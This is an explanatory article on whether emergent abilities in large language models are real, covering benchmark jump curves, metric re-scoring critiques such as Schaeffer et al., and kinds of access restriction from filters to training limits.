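# Emergent capabilities in large language models and whether they justify restricting access to new models

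## What "emergent" and "restricted access" mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers have found that larger models can do things that smaller ones cannot, such as adding three-digit numbers, and researchers have called some of these abilities emergent. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University observes that journalists, researchers and members of Congress now use the word too, often with confusion about what it means. The word matters to policy because of the argument that if a dangerous ability can appear in a new model without warning, developers or governments should limit who may use new models, or perhaps whether anyone trains them. Both parts of this argument are imprecise, because "emergent" has at least five meanings and "limiting access" covers measures as different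 as a content filter and a ban on training.

### How a model acquires its abilities

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights. These start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the network while an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters so that the network assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model. Because nobody has programmed in rules of grammar or multiplication tables, the developer learns what the model can do mostly by trying it out.

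Researchers describe a model's scale by its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Google's PaLM has 540 billion parameters and took about eight times as much compute.

Researchers usually measure how well a model predicts text by its cross-entropy loss, or "loss" for short. Suppose a text begins "The cat sat" and continues "on the mat", and the model gives "on" a probability of 1/2, then "the" 1/4, then "mat" 1/8. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability: 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The loss is the average penalty, 1.39, and lower is better. Raising the number *e* to that power gives the perplexity, here 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if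 four tokens were equally likely. A better model that gave each of the three tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Some papers call the loss log-perplexity.

Loss falls predictably with scale. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall, often of the form $L = aC^{-b}$, where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the training compute, and $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from past training runs. If $b$ were 0.05, ten times the compute would multiply the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the survey that made the term popular, notes that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. But a scaling law forecasts only an average penalty per token, and the dispute over emergence is about the tasks a model will manage at that loss, which the law does not forecast.

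A base model continues text and is awkward to use for anything else. Developers turn it into a product through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of good answers, or reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can check, such as correct solutions in mathematics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and less from size alone. A definition of emergence that mentions only "larger" models therefore fits how models were developed in 2022 better than how they are developed in 2026.

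Researchers use benchmarks to measure what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a metric, which is a rule for scoring the answers. Exact match is a strict metric that gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Researchers often use few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples before the question without changing the model's parameters.

### Senses of "emergent"

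Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They plot scores against training compute and look for tasks on which models do no better than guessing up to some point and much better beyond it. They say that better data may lower that point. They also give the example of training models to follow instructions, which at first helped only very large models, though soon afterwards other researchers got the same behaviour from smaller models of a different design. "Larger" therefore means larger among models of the same family trained the same way. Below, "emergent ability" has this sense unless qualified.

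The definition doesn't mention speed, but CSET points out that it is clearly not meant to include abilities that grow gradually. Sharpness, or how abruptly a score rises with scale, is a second idea, and it depends on the metric and the number of models available to compare. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, object that common model sizes jump from 13 billion parameters to 70 billion and then past 150 billion. An ability missing at 13 billion and present at 70 billion may have grown gradually at sizes nobody tested.

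An ability is called unpredictable when forecasts based on smaller or earlier models failed to show when it would appear, so the term describes the forecaster as much as the model. An often-quoted comparison contrasts OpenAI's forecast of a GPT-4 result, based on models with a thousandth of the compute, with tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, where even models with half the compute gave no useful guide. Rogers and Luccioni consider the comparison unfair because OpenAI had chosen its target beforehand and arranged its training to be predictable, while the BIG-Bench forecasts were unplanned. Their objection is a good one, because an ability that nobody predicted may still have been predictable if nobody tried.

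Emergent abilities are also said to be ones that nobody trained for, and Rogers and Luccioni distinguish two readings of this claim. On the strong reading, the training data held nothing from which the model could have learned the ability. They know of no evidence for that in any language model, and no method yet exists for tracing an output to the amount and kind of text behind it. On the weak reading, the developers did not know what their data would teach the model. ChatGPT's plausible but often illegal chess moves would qualify, although the web is full of chess transcripts, and Rogers and Luccioni joke that training then becomes "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". The weak reading is still the useful one for safety, because a model that turns out to be good at breaking into computers is a concern even if it learned how from text online. An untrained ability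 is therefore one the developer did not deliberately train for, whether or not it appeared suddenly.

A change can be sudden without being unpredictable. Water boils abruptly, but at a known temperature. The closest example in language models is three-digit addition. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores of 1% for a model with six billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. An answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If an answer has three digits and each is right independently with probability $p$, the whole answer is right with probability $p^3$, so those scores correspond to per-digit accuracies of roughly 22%, 43% and 93%, a much steadier climb. CSET reports that researchers who scored partial success found smooth improvement and could derive the jump from it, although they devised that measure only after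 the jump was known.

Few-shot prompting provides the reverse case, in which abilities that were not explicitly trained improve gradually. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to continue text, and Wei and colleagues write that the tasks users later gave it through examples in the prompt were not explicitly part of pretraining. Performance on many of these tasks still improves smoothly and predictably with scale.

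### The stricter sense from complexity science

The study of complex systems had the word long before, and there it has little to do with surprise. Krakauer and colleagues use fluids as an illustration. One could describe a body of water by the position and momentum of every molecule. Fluid dynamics manages with bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, and still predicts the flow. A system shows emergence, for them, when its parts reorganise in a way that permits a new and simpler description of this kind, one that predicts well while ignoring the details underneath. They name five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

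- adding more generic parts produces a new organisation that a simpler description can capture;
- a rapid or discontinuous change produces one;
- the system makes use of compressed internal representations;
- it develops a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
- what it acquires on one task serves it on others.

On this view, a jump in performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A program may do nothing useful until someone writes its last loop, and its performance then jumps although nothing has emerged. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a physicist's review that defines emergence as a property of the whole that the parts lack, gives physical examples of both points. Density changes abruptly between liquid and gas although the two do not differ in kind, while glasses acquire new properties through a smooth crossover.

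The way language models are trained also makes it harder to call their abilities emergent. In physics, intricate patterns arise from simple parts obeying simple rules, which Krakauer and colleagues call "knowledge-out". A language model is a "knowledge-in" system because training adjusts each parameter separately to absorb structure that people have already put into text. If training has in effect programmed an ability, they would not call it emergent, and finding out whether it has requires examining the model's internals as well as its test scores. Their most suggestive case is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found an internal representation of the board in it, without any increase in scale. Even here the evidence is shaky, because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and it is unclear how far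 the network relies on it to predict moves.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, takes the opposite view. He argues that the abilities are genuinely emergent because nobody can deduce them from the simple arithmetic of the individual artificial neurons; one has to train the network to discover them. He considers scale a poor criterion for emergence, because the abilities would have arisen even if developers had only ever built large models and had no small ones to compare them with. He also regards sharpness, unpredictability and lack of explicit training as aspects of a single process rather than competing definitions.

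He may be right about the metaphysics, but the criterion is too broad to guide a release decision. CSET accepts the same broad usage and concludes that every ability a neural network acquires is emergent. Rogers and Luccioni add that this would include a simple network that sorts reviews into positive and negative. If every network has the property, it can't be used to decide which ones to hold back. The criterion of Krakauer and colleagues is no better suited to that decision, because a model that finds security flaws using a large collection of rules of thumb would fail their test but be just as useful to a criminal as one that passed.

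### Kinds of restriction

Developers have many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged them in six levels according to how much of a system outsiders can reach. For the question of emergence it helps to order restrictions by how much they take away, and to include two that lie outside her scale, filters at one end and limits on training at the other. From mildest to strictest:

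1. Refusals and filters. Anyone may use the model, but post-training makes it decline certain requests, and separate software blocks harmful inputs and outputs. Users can still sometimes get what they want by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
2. Staged release. The developer makes the model available in steps, to more people or in more capable versions, and uses the intervals to study misuse, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Solaiman notes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks at the least, and sometimes years.
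3. Vetted access. Only users or organisations that the developer or a government has approved may use the model. Approved users can pass on credentials or share a screen, so the gate raises a barrier without sealing anything.
4. Internal use only. Outsiders get no access and may not know that the model exists. The developer's own staff can go on using it, which means that this measure leaves untouched any harm that begins inside the company. It also prevents independent researchers from checking the developer's claims.
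5. A halt or limit on training. The developer stops a training run, or a rule keeps it below a certain size, so that the more capable model never exists.

The first four can wait for tests of a finished model. A ceiling set before training begins has to rest on a forecast, and a decision to halt training partway through has to rest on tests of a partly trained model. Most existing schemes leave these decisions to the developer, whereas *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would have regulators administer tiers of access according to what users want the model for.

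Nearly all of this depends on the model staying on computers the developer controls. Users then reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. The developer can record what they do, limit how much they ask and cut them off. With open weights, anyone may download the model's parameters and run it elsewhere. The developer cannot recall them, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and nobody monitors what happens next. Large models still need expensive hardware, so some people cannot run them. Seger and colleagues (2023) stress in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that openness is a matter of degree. For example, a developer may publish the weights with or without the training data. Even when a model stays on the developer's servers, others can reproduce some of its capabilities through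 distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers who obtained highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

The difference between servers and open weights matters for unforeseen abilities because testing a finished model does not find them all. CSET warns that an evaluation can show that an ability is present but can rarely show that it is absent. A trick discovered later, such as asking a model to "think step by step", may also improve its results with no further training. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can respond by adding a filter or withdrawing the model, but it can do neither once the weights are public. An unforeseen ability could thus be a reason to keep weights private but not to stop training, or a reason to test for longer and then release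 everything. The evidence has to show which restrictions, if any, each sense of emergence justifies.

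## Benchmark curves that showed sudden jumps

The debate over emergence began with graphs from 2022. Some came from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and others from the survey in which Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities. The models are long out of date, but much of the later argument is about how to interpret these graphs.

### Scores plotted against compute

Each point on the survey's graphs represents one trained model. The horizontal axis shows training compute on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, and the vertical axis shows the score on one task. Wei and colleagues took most of their results from earlier papers on five model families.

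| Family | Developer | Sizes trained | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Compute of largest model relative to next largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 8 | 125 million to 175 billion | 300 billion | 14 times |
| LaMDA | Google | 13 | 2.1 million to 137 billion | 132 to 674 billion | 5 times |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 4 | 417 million to 280 billion | 300 to 325 billion | 43 times |
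| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 4 | 417 million to 70 billion | 199 billion to 1.34 trillion | 66 times |
| PaLM | Google | 3 | 8 to 540 billion | 780 billion | 9 times |

Arithmetic is the best-known case. On a BIG-bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. The score first rose clearly at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP. LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOP, roughly five times the compute. Models at these thresholds can still be poor at arithmetic. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored only 8% on three-digit addition.

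MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing on average, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. From the second-largest to the largest Gopher and Chinchilla models, scores rose most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics.

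It is unclear how many distinct abilities these jumps represent. In *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei counts 51 MMLU subjects separately and attributes 44 of them to the largest Chinchilla model. But Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that MMLU scores jump once a model learns to answer in the multiple-choice format. A model that knows some law and some biology but can't reliably pick a letter will fail both subjects, then appear to acquire both at once when it learns the format. Some of the 44 abilities may therefore be the single ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

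Word in Context is the clearest example of a misleading flat curve. In this test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When given one solved example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance at every size, even at roughly 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP. With more examples, GPT-3 reached about 55% on one set of questions, but this gain did not carry over to the official test. Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, suspected that the cause was its design, which processes text only from left to right, or its training objective of predicting the next token. They suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. PaLM kept the left-to-right design. It was still near chance at 62 billion parameters and about GPT-3's compute, but scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

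All three PaLM models had trained on the same number of tokens, so a difference in data between model families does not explain the jump. The evidence for the jump comes from a single model at a single size. Even so, GPT-3's developers had taken a flat curve as a sign that their approach might be at fault, and about eight times more compute was enough to produce the jump.

### Methods that help only large models

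Some of the reported jumps concern techniques. Wei and colleagues call a technique emergent if it helps large enough models but has no effect on smaller ones or makes them worse. The leading example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gives the model solved examples that include the intermediate steps, and the model then writes out its own steps before answering. On mathematical word problems, this beat ordinary prompting only for LaMDA models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Smaller models did worse with it than when they answered directly. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei offers the intuitive explanation that small models cannot sustain a long chain of reasoning, so their own intermediate steps lead them to wrong answers.

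Anthropic researchers found a similar result when they had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. These estimates predicted correctness better than the standard method only in the largest model they tested, which had 52 billion parameters.

Sudden jumps can appear even in fairly small models. Researchers at Google fine-tuned LaMDA models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" while adding eight-digit numbers, and the method already helped at 40 million parameters and about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The jump on Word in Context took about 28,000 times as much compute. There is no general size at which language models become capable of surprising things, and these curves don't support a rule that treats one amount of compute as the danger point.

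Techniques also make a new model harder to test. A developer who sees a method fail on a small model may wrongly conclude that it will fail on the next model too.

### How BIG-bench measured a breakthrough

In 2020, Google researchers predicted that language models would have transformative effects, but they did not know what those effects would be. They then started BIG-bench and asked other researchers to contribute difficult and varied tasks, according to Quanta Magazine (2023). The project drew 450 authors from 132 institutions.

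They described each scaling curve by two numbers. Put the models in order of size and call their scores $y_1, y_2, \dots$, with $d_i = y_i - y_{i-1}$ for the change from one model to the next. Let $I$ be the difference between the best and worst scores, with a minus sign if the best score came from a smaller model than the worst. Then

$$\text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{median}(d_i^2)}}, \qquad \text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(d_i^2)}}.$$

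One huge step among many small ones barely changes the median, so a curve that is flat except for one jump gets a high breakthroughness. The same jump raises the mean, which lowers the linearity.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 points, and the steps are 5, 10 and 70. The median squared step is 100, and dividing the range by its square root, 10, gives a breakthroughness of 8.5. The curve's linearity is about 2.1. If the scores had risen in equal steps from 5% to 90%, both measures would have been 3.

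Both formulas account for the order of the models but ignore how far apart they are in compute. A developer who skips the middle sizes therefore gets a bigger step, which may count as a "breakthrough". Breakthroughness also depends on the number of small models. Adding three smaller models to the example, each scoring 5%, raises it from 8.5 to about 24 without any change to the larger models. There is also no natural cut-off. Berti and colleagues object to a later analysis that required a score of 100, because their example falls far short of that despite a 70-point jump.

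For this reason the formulas rank tasks better than they count them. The fullest count comes from two of Wei's co-authors, who sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by eye:

- 67 tasks (32%) were emergent: scores stayed near random, then rose substantially;
- 58 (28%) improved smoothly;
- 45 (21%) were flat, with no model better than random;
- 40 (19%) fitted none of these, mostly because scores were above chance but unrelated to size. On five tasks, larger models did worse.

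Wei and colleagues acknowledge that "near-random" is a matter of judgement. The sorting also sometimes differs from the formula's results. BIG-bench's researchers had named identifying chemical elements as a task with high breakthroughness, but the two sorters classed it as smooth.

A task's type did little to predict which group it fell into. Emergent tasks were most common in analogical reasoning, word-sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. They were relatively rare in arithmetic and mathematics, which had supplied the first famous examples. A developer could not have used the list to decide which kinds of ability to watch for in a bigger model.

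### What the loss revealed

Wei and colleagues tested whether small models were improving on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump. They calculated each model's loss on the correct answer, which would have stayed flat if the models were not improving. The loss fell on all six tasks, even among the small models whose scores stayed near random.

In the three tasks that require the model to write an answer (arithmetic, transcribing from the phonetic alphabet, and unscrambling words), the loss curve also bent at about the model size where the score began to rise sharply. Wei describes the bend in the phonetic task as large and hard to predict. Loss on these tasks was smoother than the scores, but not perfectly smooth.

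The other three are classification tasks, in which the model chooses among given options. Their falling loss is harder to interpret because it fell for the wrong options as well as the right ones. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models assign less extreme probabilities. For example, on a set of two-option questions, a small model might give the right option a probability of 0.99 on half of them and 0.01 on the other half. Its accuracy is 50% and its average loss is 2.31. A larger model that gives the right option 0.6 on half and 0.4 on the other half has a loss of only 0.71, but its accuracy is still 50%. The larger model is less overconfident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

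Accuracy rose at the sizes where the probabilities of right and wrong options began to separate. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found the same pattern by following models through training and picking out six BIG-bench tasks with sharp improvement. Scores on these tasks rose sharply once a model's perplexity on held-out text fell below 8, a loss of about 2.1. For models of 30 and 175 billion parameters, the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong options began to widen at the same point. The falling loss on multiple-choice tasks is thus weak evidence that the ability had been growing all along. Wei and colleagues also could not use it to calculate where a jump would come.

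### Why partial credit is not the whole explanation

Exact-match scoring can make steady progress look like a sudden jump, as it did with three-digit addition. Wei and colleagues accept that this may happen but call it "at best an incomplete explanation" for the jumps. Their main argument is that jumps also occur on classification tasks such as MMLU and Word in Context, where a wrong choice has no partly correct work to credit. They add that strict marking of final answers does not explain why the intermediate steps suddenly become better than random.

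They also rescored three of the writing tasks with metrics that reward partial overlap with the reference answer, and the jumps remained. This rules out exact match as the sole cause of every jump. Multiple-choice marking could also produce jumps: with two options, a model gets full credit for giving the right one a probability of 51% and none for 49%. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) found that exact match and multiple-choice marking account for more than 92% of the hand-labelled emergent cases in BIG-bench, and it bases a much broader challenge to claims of emergence on how answers are scored.

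### How far to trust the curves

There is good evidence that small models failed these tests and some large ones passed. How sharply performance changed is less certain, because of the gaps between model sizes that Rogers and Luccioni object to. Chinchilla's jump on MMLU, for example, falls between two models 66-fold apart in compute. The LaMDA models were much more closely spaced. Their arithmetic score stayed near zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose between two models about a factor of five apart. The long flat stretch is real, but the rise could still have been gradual within that factor of five.

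Critics have also blamed the logarithmic axis, which squeezes large increases in compute into a short distance. Wei replotted the GPT-3 arithmetic curve on a linear axis, and the rise from 7 to 13 billion parameters was still visible. In response to the complaint about missing model sizes, he grants that the improvement might look smooth with enough intermediate models, but says that nobody could have foreseen it by extending the flat part of the curve. This reply is fair, but it defends only the claim that the improvement was unpredictable from the small models' scores, which does not require it to be sudden.

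The curves usually show one training run per model size. Zhao and colleagues argue that the random seed can make improvement on the same task look smooth or abrupt, so a curve based on single runs may show a jump at the wrong size or where there is none.

Comparisons between model families are also hard to interpret because the families differ in more than size. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, including logic puzzles and guessing a film from emoji, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, despite having more parameters and using more compute. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have done better because its training text included more code and more languages, and because of details such as how it splits numbers into digits. Nobody tested these factors separately because of the cost. A compute limit based on one family's threshold could therefore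 miss a smaller model trained on better data.

### What became of the tasks

When BIG-bench appeared in 2022, the best models averaged under 20 on a scale where 100 meant very good performance and human experts were expected to score close to 100. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 later equalled or beat people on 17 of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. One contributor, Kim, had written questions on whether a sentence about sport was plausible, such as a claim that Tom Brady, an American football player, scored in a basketball final. In *1 Year of a Challenging Big-Bench Task*, Kim considered the task essentially solved a little over a year after contributing it.

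Later models succeeded at some kinds of task that every earlier model had failed. Wei and colleagues had listed such tasks, including program synthesis and a Python programming challenge, as prime candidates for future emergence. Berti and colleagues cite a score of 93.7% on code generation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. That score comes from a different test, and newer models differ from older ones in training methods as well as size, so it does not show that scale alone caused the improvement.

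Changing the training objective could also change the scores with almost no extra compute. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) describes how researchers briefly continued PaLM's training with a different objective, then tested it on 21 BIG-bench tasks, chosen because PaLM's scores had jumped at its largest size or because it still performed poorly on them. The average score rose from 64.3 to 67.7. On "navigate", one of the tasks Wei and colleagues had classed as flat, the score rose from 55.3 to 67.0, though on another task it fell by almost six points.

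In the largest later comparison, a 2025 study summarised by Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks including MMLU, and 4,569 on six harder ones. They found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. On the easier set, gains levelled off at around seven billion parameters, about the size at which Gopher and Chinchilla had scored no better than chance on MMLU. These results are good evidence that better training reduces the model size needed for a task, but weaker evidence that no single model family jumps. Sun and Wang pooled models with different data and training, and abrupt rises at different sizes can average out to a smooth curve.

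## Re-scoring the same answers with other metrics

A benchmark score depends on the marking rule as well as on the model. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many of the jumps reported in 2022 came from the marking rule. They re-marked answers that models had already given and found that sudden improvements became gradual. They define an emergent ability as a change that is both sharp and unpredictable, which is stricter than Wei and colleagues' one-line definition. An ability that small models lack and large models have can therefore appear to improve gradually after re-scoring and still count as emergent in the sense used here.

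### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The argument starts from scaling laws. Write $\ell$ for the loss on each token of the correct answer, and suppose that it falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, for instance as $\ell(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}$ with $c$ positive and $\alpha$ negative. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so that probability is

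$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)},$$

which climbs smoothly towards 1. The calculation that gave $p^3$ for a three-digit sum extends to an answer of $L$ tokens. If the model gets each token right independently, its exact-match score is

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{L} = e^{-L\,\ell(N)}.$$

One alternative is token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the model's answers always have the right length, the expected distance is $L(1-p)$, which falls in proportion to the error rate per token. The two metrics compare as follows for a ten-token answer.

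| Chance that each token is right ($p$) | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match ($p^{10}$) | Chance that a 100-question test records no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 0.03 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 | almost 0 |

The average number of correct tokens rises by two from the first row to the second and by two again from the second to the third. Exact match rises by three percentage points in the first step and by 32 in the second.

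The last column shows a further problem, which Schaeffer and colleagues call resolution. A test of 100 questions can only produce whole-percentage scores. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will usually score 0%, and so will a model with a rate of 0.01%, so the test will usually miss the improvement from one to the other. Even with 1,000 questions, the model in the first row would have a 38% chance of scoring zero. Edit distance has much less of this problem because every token of every answer supplies a measurement. Schaeffer and colleagues add a third factor, the small number of large models, which leaves few points on the steep part of the curve.

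The steepness of the curve also depends on how fast the loss falls. If making the model in the first row ten times larger halved its loss per token, three such enlargements would take exact match from 0.1% to 3%, 18% and then 42%, a gradual rise. If each enlargement instead cut the loss to a tenth, the first alone would take exact match from 0.1% to 50%. The formula explains a sharp rise only where the loss on that task falls quickly, which a scaling law for text in general does not guarantee.

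### When errors come together

Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote that the independence assumption "is not true". They keep it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. They also assume the same error rate for every token, which they acknowledge is false.

Exact-match scores can depend heavily on whether token errors are independent or cluster in the same answers. When a model adds numbers, a carrying mistake can also make the next digit wrong, so errors tend to cluster. If a model gets 50% of tokens right on ten-token answers and its errors are independent, its exact-match score is 0.1%. If all its errors fell in the same half of the answers, the score would be 50%. In that extreme case, exact match would equal the per-token accuracy $p$ at every model size and rise just as smoothly, so the metric could not cause a jump. Clustering therefore reduces how much of a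 jump the choice of metric can explain.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested how errors combine in much newer models. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 eight kinds of repetitive task, including addition and reversing a list, and varied the length, using about 200,000 prompts in all. The independent-error formula did not fit well. They propose instead that small inaccuracies build up as the model processes a long input, and that it writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: $r$, which measures the noise, and $q$, roughly the number of wrong alternatives that compete with the right token. When $q$ is 2, the accuracy on a task of length $c$ simplifies to

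$$1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

With $r = 0.001$, this gives an accuracy of nearly 100% at length 10, 67% at length 30 and 10% at length 100. A curve that assumes independent errors and matches at length 30 gives 88% at length 10 and 26% at length 100. The formula fitted most tasks closely but failed completely on one. The experiment varied task length, not model size within one family, so it does not directly test the explanation for the 2022 jumps. It does show that $p^L$ is an unreliable way to calculate a score from the error rate per token.

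Long written answers depart from the formula in another way. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, review evidence that only 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, and propose that most of the risk of error lies in these key tokens. The exponent would then be the number of key tokens, which may grow much more slowly than the length of the answer. They based this proposal on other researchers' results and have not fitted it to any benchmark. It is also less relevant to sums, where every digit must be right.

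### GPT-3's arithmetic

For their first test Schaeffer and colleagues used four GPT-3 models available through OpenAI's API, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, after seeing two solved examples. Schaeffer and colleagues had made three predictions:

- With token edit distance in place of exact match, the same outputs should show smooth improvement.
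- With many more test questions, even exact match should show that small models sometimes succeed.
- As the correct answer gets longer, exact match should fall roughly geometrically, as $p^L$ does, and edit distance should worsen roughly in proportion to length.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that all three of its predictions held. On arithmetic problems with four- or five-digit answers, performance jumped as models grew when scored by exact match, but not when scored by edit distance. With larger test sets, every model, including the smallest, scored above chance. Both metrics were applied to the same outputs, so the difference between the two curves can only come from the scoring.

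Berti and colleagues doubt that the new curves are smooth. They see irregularities in them and point out that Schaeffer and colleagues judged the match with their formula by eye, without a statistical test. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis in the plot of the larger test sets, because the step from 10% to 100% takes up only as much room as the step from 0.1% to 1%. For the longer answers, accuracy still went from under 10% to nearly 100% at the largest size.

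The larger test sets show that the small models had some ability, and a logarithmic axis is the natural way to display it, but the final rise is just as large. Four models are also too few to establish that performance improves smoothly, particularly since the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the second largest. Gaps between model sizes can make a jump look sharper than it was, but they can also make an irregular curve look smooth.

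Berti and colleagues also object to edit distance itself. The sum 4237 + 5487 is 9724. Edit distance gives the answers 2724 and 9725 the same score because each has one wrong digit, although the first is off by 7,000 and the second by 1. It therefore measures how much of the answer is correct as a string of symbols, which is the quantity in the formula, but is a poor measure of how close the model came to the right number.

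### Metrics across BIG-bench

Outsiders could not query most of the other models with reported jumps, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results for the second test. They reasoned that if jumps reflect real changes in a model, scores on a task that shows a jump should jump under every reasonable metric. They calculated the breakthroughness of BIG-bench results under each of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. At most five metrics showed any emergent ability. In the list that Wei had labelled by hand, jumps appeared under only four metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice marking accounted for the 92% share mentioned earlier.

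That share is striking, but its significance depends on how often BIG-bench uses those two metrics. If nine tasks in ten were scored with them, about nine jumps in ten would appear under them even if the metric made no difference. Testing whether the metric matters requires comparing different metrics on the same task. BIG-bench often scores a task in several ways, and Schaeffer and colleagues take the absence of jumps under the other metrics as evidence that the choice of metric matters.

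"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns about the number of comparisons. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million). Among so many curves, a few will jump by chance. This is a good reason to distrust a single odd curve picked from the collection, but a weaker reason to doubt the arithmetic results, where GPT-3 and LaMDA independently showed the same pattern.

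### Jumps made on purpose

The third test ran the argument in reverse. Researchers had not reported abrupt new abilities in image models, so Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce some by changing only the marking. They did this with three kinds of network:

- A convolutional network, a standard design for images, learned to recognise handwritten digits. Its accuracy on single images rose steadily with size. When they gave credit only if it recognised every image in a set, the curve stayed low and then shot up.
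- A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learned to classify handwritten characters from many alphabets. Requiring a whole sequence of correct answers again produced a jump.
- An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, made steadily smaller errors as it grew. They then counted only the images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, and at some cut-offs the network seemed to acquire the ability to rebuild images all at once.

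These experiments leave little doubt that a metric can create a jump, but they don't show that metrics created the jumps in language models. The first experiment also suits the formula unusually well because the digit images are separate test items, so errors on them aren't linked by carrying, as they can be in arithmetic.

### Multiple-choice questions and partial credit

Wei and colleagues mainly objected that scores also jump on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute those jumps to marking each choice right or wrong, with no partial credit.

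To test this, they took tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under multiple-choice marking and re-scored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a question with two options, the Brier score is $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability given to the right option, and lower is better. The sample was small, however. Berti and colleagues count three tasks, and say that one of them had shown no jump under the original metric either.

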